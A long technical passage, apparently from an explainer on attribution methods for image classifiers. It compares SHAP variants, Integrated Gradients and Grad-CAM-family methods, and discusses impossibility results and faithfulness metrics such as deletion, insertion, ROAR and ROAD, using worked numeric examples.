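Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the computation, but each order takes one run of the network per feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a single order for a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 runs. Practical versions of SHAP therefore either use fewer features or use the network's internal computations.

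### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression, usually with superpixels as the features. It samples coalitions, runs the network on each masked image, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible. LIME does much the same with weights that its designers picked by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

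$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the linear model to fit both exactly and so guarantees completeness. In the horse example, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression can be done by hand. Without the completeness constraint, the best coefficient for each region is the average of what the region adds when it appears first and when it appears last. These averages are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. They sum to 0.75 instead of 0.8, so the regression adds a third of the missing 0.05 to each, giving 0.467, 0.267 and 0.067.

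With 49 superpixels, the coalitions with one visible superpixel have a combined weight of 1, compared with 0.08 for all those with 24. The method therefore relies heavily on images that are almost entirely hidden or almost entirely visible.

Each sampled coalition requires one run of the network for each replacement image. With too few samples, the values change each time they are estimated. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel, and a photograph has far more pixels than these images.

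### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP needs less computation because it considers fewer orderings of the features. It arranges the features in a tree, divides the credit between the two largest groups, and then divides each group's credit among its members, down to single features. According to the SHAP documentation, the running time for $M$ features grows with $M^2$ if the tree is balanced, instead of $2^M$.

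The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. If A and B form a group in the horse example, only the four orders that keep them next to each other count. The values become 0.475 for the head, 0.275 for the rest of the horse and 0.05 for the background. If B and C form the group instead, the values are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.075. The background's value thus changes by half, from 0.05 to 0.075, although the network and the photograph are the same. More computing time does not bring Owen values closer to Shapley values, because they are the answer to a slightly different question. (The two coincide for linear models.)

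For images, SHAP's masking tool builds the tree by cutting the picture along horizontal and vertical lines, so the groups are rectangles rather than superpixels. For 50,176 pixels, even $M^2$ runs would be about 2.5 billion, so users set a limit on the number of runs, and the method stops dividing when it reaches the limit. All pixels in an undivided rectangle receive an equal share of its credit, so a block of a thousand pixels may have only one distinct value, even though the map has a number for every pixel.

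### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP uses the network's internal activations to give attributions for single pixels. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares every activation with its value on a reference image and passes the differences backwards from the output to the pixels. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for each small component, such as one ReLU, and chains them together. Many networks have a component that works like the story of the three men, keeping only the largest activation in a block. An ordinary gradient gives all the credit to the activation of 5, whereas Deep SHAP gives the three activations credits of 3, 2 and 0.

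This takes about one backward pass per reference image, compared with thousands of forward passes for Kernel SHAP. However, chaining the components gives exact Shapley values only under strong assumptions. Lundberg and Lee assume that features are independent and the network is linear, but deep networks are not linear.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with DeepLIFT. They compare two networks:

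$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$ both output 1, and at a baseline of zeros both output 0. Their exact Shapley values are therefore also the same, 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. DeepLIFT gives these values for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. With a single reference and no maximum to compute, Deep SHAP follows the same steps as DeepLIFT and gives the same values. Both pairs of values sum to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the error.

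### Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP

Integrated Gradients is the closest relative of SHAP among the methods that use gradients. Instead of switching features on one at a time, it fades the whole image in gradually from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

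Averaging the gradient along the path solves the problem of the horse's mane, where the score has levelled off and the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x=2$ is 0, but between 0 and 2 it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

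Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for ordinary networks. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The number of computations doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which is the method's main practical advantage over sampling orders.

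Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even when both are computed exactly. Consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated Gradients scales both features up together from the baseline, so $x_1$ is always the smaller and gets all the credit. Shapley's method switches on one feature at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is switched on, so each feature gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Both methods satisfy completeness, so choosing between them on axiomatic grounds requires further axioms.

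The 2017 paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. One set combines completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom with a stronger form of symmetry.

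Gradient SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\bigr]$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')$ is the Integrated Gradients attribution of feature $i$ for the baseline $x'$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of background images, usually from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) applies this version to images of blood cells that may contain malaria parasites. One can estimate the average by repeatedly picking a random background image and a random point on the path, computing one gradient each time. With enough picks, the estimate approaches the average of Integrated Gradients, which can still differ from the Shapley value, as it does for functions like $\min(x_1,x_2)$.

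### Fineness is a choice

All these methods are called SHAP, so a "SHAP map" of a photograph may contain 49 different values or 50,176. Many of these maps are coarse. The code in SHAP's *image plot* example uses Partition SHAP as the default for images. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* starts with "a quick run with a few evaluations", which can only yield large rectangles. A paper that describes such a map as pixel-level evidence overstates the map's detail.

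Finer attributions can reveal details that coarse ones miss. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The edges of lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. A superpixel covering a whole lesion would have a single value, in which the positive and negative attributions partly cancel.

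A single pixel, however, rarely means anything to a person. A doctor may want to know how much a whole lesion contributed. One can add up the attributions of its pixels or treat the lesion as one feature from the start, but the two methods can give different results. In the horse example, the Shapley values of A and B add up to 0.733. Treating the whole horse as one region gives 0.75, the average of the 0.7 it adds when it comes before the background and the 0.8 it adds when it comes after.

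### What replaces a hidden region

The replacement affects the result at least as much as the segmentation. The simplest case is a linear model, for which Lundberg and Lee give the exact values:

$$\phi_i=w_i\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\bigr)$$

Suppose a pixel has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its attribution is 1.2 relative to a black image, 0.2 relative to an average brightness of 0.5, and −0.8 relative to a white image. All three are correct because each compares the same pixel with a different baseline. A red or blue spot on a SHAP map is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the baseline.

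For deep networks, the replacement also affects what the network recognises. A black patch removes the horse's head but adds a dark shape with sharp edges, which the network may react to. A blurred patch avoids the edges but keeps the colour and rough outline. If those are enough for the network to recognise a horse, the head will receive little credit even though the network relies on it. Patches from background images look natural but may contain another recognisable object, such as a cow. Inpainting, which fills the gap based on its surroundings, works well for removing a photographer's tag from grass, but it may reconstruct part of the horse when the gap is in the middle of the animal.

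SHAP's image masker offers blurring, two kinds of inpainting and a user-supplied fill value. It's easy to report the wrong option. In the *image plot* example, a code comment describes a blurred background, but the next line selects inpainting.

### Interventional and conditional value functions

Background images can fill the gaps in two ways, which correspond to different value functions. The interventional version keeps the visible features fixed and fills in the others from random images, whether or not the two parts fit together:

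$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $\bar S$ stands for the hidden features. The conditional version uses only images that match the visible features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent of each other. Pixels in photographs are not independent, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The difference matters a great deal for detecting shortcuts. Suppose half of the training images show horses, and every horse image has a tag but no other image does. Suppose also that a network ignores the tag and outputs 1 for a horse and 0 otherwise. The baseline prediction is 0.5 and the output for a tagged horse is 1, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 among the features.

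The interventional version gives 0.5 to the horse and nothing to the tag, because adding the tag to a random picture doesn't change the output. In the conditional version, the tag alone raises the expected output to 1, as the horse does, because every picture with the tag shows a horse. By symmetry, each gets 0.25. Someone looking for shortcuts would wrongly conclude from these values that the network uses the tag.

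The interventional version is thus better for finding out what the network uses. But it runs the network on images unlike any in the training data, such as a tagged picture without a horse or a horse's head surrounded by pieces of a kitchen. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixtures could distort the attributions, though they did not test this. If the network responds strangely to a mixture, that response becomes part of the attribution, even if the network never responds that way to a real photograph.

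Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but to make it practical they assume the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional version. If they also assume the model is linear, they can replace all hidden features with their average values and run the network only once per coalition. Both assumptions are false for images. A faithful conditional version would need a good model of what the hidden part of a photograph could look like.

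Partition SHAP partly addresses the problem of correlated features. If correlated features form a group in the tree, the group's total credit does not depend on images that show some of them and hide others. However, the tree for images groups neighbouring pixels, so correlated features that are far apart, such as a horse and a tag in the far corner, do not form a group of their own.

### The impossibility theorem

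People often read attributions as statements about what would happen if a feature changed. A positive value seems to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion is safe in general. Their theorem applies to every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP. (The weak form concerns models that are a sum of separate functions of each feature. Each feature's attribution must then depend only on its own function.)

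The theorem is about how the output behaves when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. One such question is whether to raise or lower the feature in order to raise the output, for instance for someone who wants a loan. Another is whether the output responds to the feature at all, for instance to a watermark on an X-ray. There are two main assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. A black image usually does, and so does a set of training images if a single one falls outside.
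- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size are.

In an invented example, the only feature is the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.5 in the input and 0 in the baseline. One network outputs 3 at every brightness. Another network's output is 3 at brightness 0, falls to 1 at 0.25, returns to 3 at 0.5, and keeps rising. By completeness, both attributions are 3 − 3 = 0. Yet changing the brightness by up to 0.1 in either direction from 0.5 has no effect on the first network's output and a strong effect on the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution by changing the function further away.

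They state the result in terms of a test that decides between two kinds of behaviour by looking only at the attributions. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a response, for the worst-case model that has one. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no response, for the worst-case model without one. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

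A coin toss has 0.5 for both, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be useful for some networks that people actually train. But a user who wants to rely on them for these questions needs further reason to believe that the network is not one of the bad cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the bad cases are not rare. For a simple family of polynomials with one random coefficient, and under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three datasets of small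 images. The image result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because they computed SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels but tested individual pixels, whose effects a group's value can hardly predict.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution method reliable for questions about local changes. Surveys sometimes misstate this theorem. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients each satisfy both completeness and linearity.

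*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. To avoid the problem, it attributes the output to groups of features instead of single ones, and it gives a positive result for such groups. This supports using regions, provided that they match the correlations between features.

Completeness still holds despite the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, so a SHAP map remains a valid division of the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Most methods also recover the behaviour of linear models correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes because it measures the model's response to them. The theorem does not cover the conditional version of SHAP, which would need a different proof, or changes that go all the way to a single fixed baseline. Even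 for a change to that baseline, a region's Shapley value need not equal the effect of removing the region, as the horse's head shows.

The most general alternative is to change the feature and run the network again. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

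$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report one that isn't there. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply with the number of features that vary at once, and for the ten pixels of a small watermark Bilodeau and colleagues arrive at about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. That is still fewer than the 50,000 samples that Lundberg and Lee used for one handwritten digit. Someone with a particular suspicion can often test it more cheaply, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the photographer's tag.

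## How are Grad-CAM and SHAP related mathematically?

Grad-CAM multiplies activations by gradients, while SHAP uses Shapley's rule, which averages the effect of revealing each feature over different orders. Cai connects the two by applying Shapley's rule to the positions in a layer of feature maps instead of to pixels. With one approximation, this produces HiResCAM, and in some networks it also produces Grad-CAM.

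### Positions as players

Suppose a layer has 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions. Each position holds 512 activations, one from every feature map, and Cai treats these together as one player. The value $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the output of the remaining layers when all activations at positions outside $S$ are set to zero. The layers before the feature maps run once, as usual, and are not part of the game.

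Like 49 superpixels, 49 positions have about 560 trillion coalitions. Cai avoids evaluating them by replacing $v$ with its first-order approximation, which extends the function's slope at the actual activations in a straight line. Let $a$ be the list of all activations, $a_S$ the same list with zeros at the absent positions, and $a_j$ the list with zeros everywhere except at position $j$. If $g$ is the list of gradients at $a$ and $N$ is the set of all positions, then

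$$v(S)\approx v(N)+g\cdot(a_S-a)$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Revealing position $j$ adds $a_j$ to $a_S$:

$$v(S\cup\{j\})\approx v(N)+g\cdot(a_S+a_j-a)$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives what position $j$ adds to the coalition:

$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\approx g\cdot a_j$$

The coalition $S$ has dropped out, so position $j$ adds the same amount in every order. The average over all orders is that same amount, and with the class score as the output it is

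$$\phi_j\approx\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_j}\,A^k_j$$

This is a cell of the HiResCAM heatmap before ReLU. In the 2 × 2 example that compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, the score was a weighted sum, so the approximation is exact and the Shapley values equal HiResCAM's values, 12 and −2.

Grad-CAM replaces each gradient with the average for its feature map. In the same example, its cells are 2 and 1, which sum to 3, although the score is 10. Cai argues for averaging on the grounds that gradients can be noisy or vanish, whereas activations reliably keep the layout of the image. That may be a good practical reason, but it isn't a derivation from Shapley's rule. The framework gives HiResCAM an approximate Shapley interpretation, which Grad-CAM shares only where averaging doesn't change the result.

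Averaging the gradients over positions doesn't change them when the layer feeds global average pooling. If a single linear layer follows the pooling, as in an ordinary ResNet, the class score is linear in the activations and the approximation is exact. Before Grad-CAM applies its final ReLU, the heatmap values for that layer are therefore SHAP values for 49 features, the layer's spatial positions, with zero activations as the baseline. Kernel SHAP would return the same 49 numbers for these positions and this baseline.

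### Where the approximation fails

Suppose that a photograph shows two horses, and that either one is enough for the maximum output. Let $a$ and $b$ now be single activations, one for each horse, with

$$f=\min(1,\,a+b)$$

and $a=b=1$. With zero for an absent activation, the output is 0 if both are absent and 1 otherwise. Whichever horse comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But $a+b$ is 2, well past the point where the function levels off, and both gradients are zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM leave both horses blank, and someone who looks at the heatmap might conclude that the network ignored them.

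The approximation can also overestimate contributions. If the output is $ab$, so that both activations are needed, each gradient is 1 and the two cells' contributions sum to 2, but the output is only 1. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each.

One remedy is to average the gradient between baseline and input, as Integrated Gradients does, which gives the correct 0.5 for each horse. Eshghi and colleagues apply this to Grad-CAM's scores in a variant called Integrated Grad-CAM, which requires more gradient computations. Gradient SHAP also averages gradients between baseline and input. According to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), using it for Shapley values assumes that the features are independent and the model is roughly linear between the two points. If the model is exactly linear there, one gradient is enough.

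Many attribution methods differ mainly in which gradient they use. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) cites earlier work that describes DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. HiResCAM fits this description if we treat the feature maps as the input and leave the gradient unmodified.

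### ShapleyCAM

Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds the second-order term of the approximation. This term uses the Hessian $H$, a table of how fast each gradient changes as each activation changes. What a position adds now depends on which others are present. Averaged over all orders, however, any other position comes before position $j$ exactly half the time, and the sum simplifies to

$$\phi_j\approx\left(g-\tfrac12 Ha\right)\cdot a_j$$

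where $a$ is again the list of all activations. The formula is exact for any function without terms above the second order. It gives the correct 0.5 each for $ab$, for instance, and also for

$$f=a+b-ab$$

At $a=b=1$ both gradients of this function are zero, but each entry of $Ha$ is −1, so each activation receives 0.5.

ShapleyCAM still gives zero for $\min(1,a+b)$, which has the same values on all four coalitions, because the function is constant around the input and both its gradient and Hessian are zero there. The Hessian is also zero almost everywhere for the class scores of networks built from convolutions, ReLU and pooling, because these scores are piecewise linear. ShapleyCAM would therefore be identical to Grad-CAM when applied to the class score of such a network.

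Cai applies it to a different output, the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability. The logarithm gives this output some curvature. Cai adds the score because gradients of the probability alone vanish when the network is very confident. For example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl in one picture with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the animal when it used the probability, but succeeded when it used the score or the combined output.

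Cai compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12 networks. The main measure, ADCC, runs from 0 to 100. Heatmaps score higher if they cover little of the image, preserve the class probability when they mask the image, and stay similar when recomputed on the masked image. At the layer before pooling, ShapleyCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on all 12 networks, but by at most 0.15 points. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 and Grad-CAM 78.64, compared with 48.77 for feature maps with random weights. ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to process the whole set, and Grad-CAM took 30.

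The choice of output mattered far more than the Hessian. Average Drop is the average percentage by which the class probability falls when the heatmap masks the image. On ResNet-18, switching Grad-CAM from the class score to the combined output reduced it from 30.2% to 18.7%, and adding the Hessian reduced it by a further 0.02 points. (The new heatmaps also covered more of the image, which in itself helps to preserve the probability.)

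Swin transformers have nonzero curvature because self-attention is a smooth nonlinear operation. At an earlier layer in four of these networks, ShapleyCAM's ADCC was 8 to 21 points higher than Grad-CAM's. But ShapleyCAM beat random weights on only one of the four, by 0.2 points. Cai suggests that self-attention may be too complex for approximations based on slopes and curvature. A formula that uses these values at one point cannot be expected to predict what happens when most of the activations are zero.

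ShapleyCAM averages its corrected gradients within each feature map, as Grad-CAM does. Two variants keep a separate value for each position. ShapleyCAM-H uses the formula above, while ShapleyCAM-E drops negative products before summing across feature maps.

### Shap-CAM

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also treats positions as players, but without using gradients. It reveals the positions one at a time in 10,000 random orders and averages the change in class probability that each one causes. With 14 × 14 positions, this takes almost two million runs of the remaining layers for one image. Because the method measures the class probability with partly hidden feature maps, it can detect a position's contribution even where the function is flat and the gradient is near zero.

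Shap-CAM replaces the activations at an absent position with the average of the feature map instead of zeros. In the example with two horses, if the two activations make up the whole feature map, their average is 1, so hiding either one changes nothing and both receive zero attribution. These zeros result from the new baseline rather than from approximation error, because the attributions now measure whether a position supports the class more than an average position would. If each feature map is averaged separately and the layer feeds global average pooling, hiding every position leaves the pooled values unchanged, so by completeness the attributions sum to zero whatever the network predicts.

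On 2,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16, Shap-CAM had an Average Drop of 28.0%, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The class probability rose after masking in 31.8% of images with Shap-CAM and 19.6% with Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the Average Drop was 13.2% for Shap-CAM and 28.5% for Grad-CAM. These are large improvements, but Score-CAM, which doesn't use Shapley values, already had Average Drops of 31.5% on ImageNet and 15.6% on PASCAL VOC. Shap-CAM hardly improved localisation, with 40.45% of the heatmap inside the object's bounding box, compared with 39.95% for Grad-CAM.

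### LIFT-CAM

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) treats each feature map as a player and sets absent maps to zero. Its method, LIFT-CAM, uses DeepLIFT to estimate each map's Shapley value in a single backward pass, then uses that value as the map's weight in the heatmap. DeepLIFT uses the average slope between baseline and input instead of the slope at the input, so it gives the correct 0.5 in the example with two horses. The estimates are exact if the remaining layers are linear, as they are in a ResNet.

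However, the resulting heatmap is not a SHAP map of the image, because LIFT-CAM's weights satisfy completeness but the heatmap's cells don't. With global average pooling, the class score is the sum of $w_k^c F_k$, where $F_k$ is the average of feature map $k$. These terms are the Shapley values of the feature maps. CAM multiplies each feature map by $w_k^c$, but LIFT-CAM multiplies it by $w_k^c F_k$ and so counts $F_k$ twice when the cells are averaged. For example, if two feature maps have $w_k^c = 1$ and averages of 3 and 1, the score is 4. The cells of CAM's heatmap average 4, while those of LIFT-CAM's average 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.

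Weighting each feature map by a single Shapley value also has the same drawback as Grad-CAM's weighting. In the 2 × 2 example, the feature map's exact Shapley value is 10, and multiplying the map by 10 still highlights the lower-right cell, even though that cell reduced the score.

Jung and Oh tested whether better estimates of the Shapley values produce better heatmaps. They estimated the weights from random orders of VGG-16's feature maps and called this version SHAP-CAM, although it has different players from Shap-CAM. Increasing the number of random orders from 1 to 100 lowered Average Drop from 22.9% to 16.7% on PASCAL VOC, but only from 28.2% to 27.5% on ImageNet. Eshghi and colleagues report that LIFT-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet in tests that add or remove the highlighted pixels step by step. It also placed more of the heatmap inside the bounding boxes.

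### The differences that remain

The methods differ in the game they set up and in how they estimate its result:

| Method | Players | Absent player replaced by | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Positions in a layer | Zeros | Gradient at the input |
| ShapleyCAM-H | Positions in a layer | Zeros | Gradient and Hessian at the input |
| Shap-CAM | Positions in a layer | Average activation | Sampled orders |
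| LIFT-CAM | Whole feature maps | Zeros | Average slope from zero to the input |
| Kernel SHAP on an image | Superpixels | Blurred, inpainted or other pixels | Sampled coalitions |

Hiding a position has a different effect from hiding the pixels under it. Covering the horse's head in the photograph changes every cell whose receptive field includes the head, but setting one cell to zero leaves its neighbours unchanged, and they may carry the same evidence. A blank photograph also does not produce zero activations, because most layers add constants. A SHAP map of the pixels and a HiResCAM heatmap therefore divide up different totals, even if both explain the same class score.

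Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because they rest on different assumptions. This holds when the attributions use different players or baselines. But for the blank heatmap of the two horses, HiResCAM and the exact calculation use the same players and baseline, and they disagree because the gradient is a bad estimate.

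ReLU and rescaling cause two more differences, both easy to remove. Saving HiResCAM's values before these steps preserves the sign and amount of each contribution, such as the 12 and −2 in the 2 × 2 example. For an ordinary ResNet, these values provide much of what people use SHAP for.

### Does Grad-CAM show where and SHAP show why?

When the features are pixels or superpixels, a SHAP value measures how much a region of the image contributed to the prediction, but not why. For example, a value of +3.5 for a horse's head doesn't show whether the ears, the bridle or the texture of the coat was responsible. Dividing the head into pixels would locate the contribution more precisely but still wouldn't explain it. Grad-CAM doesn't always show which regions supported the prediction, because it can leave regions blank that the network relied on and mark regions that lowered the score.

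SHAP does provide another kind of information when the features have their own meanings. If a model predicts heart disease from a patient's records, an attribution of +0.2 for an age of 71 shows which feature affected the prediction and by how much. In human movement data, the position and velocity of a wrist can be separate features. A heatmap over the body would give the wrist a single colour, whereas SHAP can show that its velocity raised the score and its position lowered it. But this information comes from the choice of features rather than from Shapley's rule. Multiplying each feature by its gradient would also give separate numbers for position and velocity, although they might be less accurate.

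The Shapley values in LIFT-CAM come closer to the slogan than a SHAP map of pixels does. Each one measures how much a learned pattern contributed to the prediction, and the feature map shows where the pattern occurs. If we knew that a feature map responds to bridles, its Shapley value would give part of the reason for the prediction. But few feature maps have such a clear meaning, and the separate contributions are lost when the feature maps are added up to make a heatmap.

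"Why" can also mean "why a horse rather than a cow?" Either method can address this if the user explains the difference between the two class scores. Explaining the probability has a similar effect. Cai proves that the Grad-CAM heatmap for the probability of class $c$, before ReLU, is

$$E_c^{\text{post}}=p^c\sum_{k\neq c}p^k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

where $p^k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $E_k$ is the heatmap for its score. A region that supports "horse" and "cow" equally cancels out of the comparison between them. The user gets the answer to a different question by changing the output, without switching from Grad-CAM to SHAP.

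A SHAP map has finer resolution than a heatmap and also measures something different. One way to separate these two differences is to run SHAP on a 7 × 7 grid of squares, so that it has as many regions as the heatmap. If the two maps agree, the pixel-level version mainly adds detail. If they disagree, one can estimate the Shapley values of the 49 activation positions, setting absent ones to zero, and compare them with HiResCAM's values. If these differ, the gradient gives a poor estimate of the Shapley values. If they match, the maps disagree because SHAP hides pixels instead of activations, and higher resolution will not resolve the disagreement.

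## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

For most photographs, nobody knows how much each region contributed to a prediction, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They remove the pixels that a map marks, compare the map with objects that people have outlined, use tasks where they control which regions matter, or change the network and see whether the explanation changes too. A bad explanation can do well on any of these tests, and some of the tests favour coarse maps over fine ones regardless of what the network does.

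### Deletion and insertion

If a map marks the pixels that support "horse", removing those pixels should quickly lower the probability of "horse". *RISE* (2018), which explains predictions by masking images at random, turns this idea into two measures of faithfulness. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. Each measure is the area under the curve of the probability against the share of pixels removed or added. A faithful map should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

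Suppose that a photograph has four equal parts, showing a horse's head, its legs, a fence and some grass. Two maps rank these parts differently. With invented numbers, the probability of "horse" falls as follows:

| Parts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (head, legs, fence, grass) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Map B (fence, head, legs, grass) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

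Averaging each pair of neighbouring values and then averaging the results gives the area. The area is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.30 for map A and (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.50 for map B. Map A is better because map B starts with the fence, which has no effect on the prediction.

Deletion can score a correct map poorly when the evidence is redundant. In the photograph with two horses, either horse is enough for the maximum output, so removing the first one doesn't lower it. The deletion curve therefore starts flat even if the map ranks both horses at the top. Insertion works better in this case because the first horse to appear raises the output at once.

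A bigger problem, which SHAP shares, is that removing parts of the image produces images unlike any in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the fill rather than to the loss of the horse's head. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) makes this objection to both deletion and insertion. The choice of fill can also favour one method. For example, a SHAP map computed with blurred patches has an advantage over Grad-CAM, which never masks the image, in a test that also fills the gaps with blur.

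The order of removal matters too. Some researchers remove the least important pixels first, so a good map keeps accuracy high for as long as possible. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, note that the two orders often give contradictory results, so a method that scores well under one may score poorly under the other.

### Retraining after removal

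*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deals with the unfamiliar images by training a new network on them, in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). In every training and test image, ROAR replaces a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest attributions, with a constant value. It then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures the network's accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall in accuracy is a good score for the attribution method because it means the removed pixels held information the network needed. The paper repeats each training run five times, so comparing three methods at five levels of removal takes 75 runs.

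However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises horses only by the photographer's tag. A faithful map marks the tag, and ROAR removes it. The new network then learns to recognise the horses themselves and does about as well as before, so the faithful map gets a poor score. The ROAR paper acknowledges a version of this problem, in which accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed.

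In this example the new network might not even need the horses. Every picture that had a tag now has a blank patch in the corner, which predicts "horse" as well as the tag did. Rong and colleagues show that such leaks can seriously distort the result. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after removal, and let $I$ measure how many bits of information one thing gives about another. Then

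$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the information in the pattern of removed pixels. The third offsets the second to the extent that the pattern is hard to make out in the altered image.

Their example is a task with two classes, determined by whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A perfect map marks the object. After removal, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The gap is on the same side as the object, so the second term is 1 bit if both sides are equally common. With a black fill, the gap is visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The new network can therefore reach 100% accuracy, which gives the perfect map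 the worst possible score. With an undetectable fill, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, as it should be for a perfect map.

Rong and colleagues therefore propose ROAD (remove and debias), which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise to make the gap harder to see. They found that the two orders of removal then gave more consistent rankings, and that skipping the retraining made little difference. Skipping it saves up to 99% of the computation and lets the test run on the original network again, which is an advantage for judging faithfulness.

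### The bonus for smooth maps

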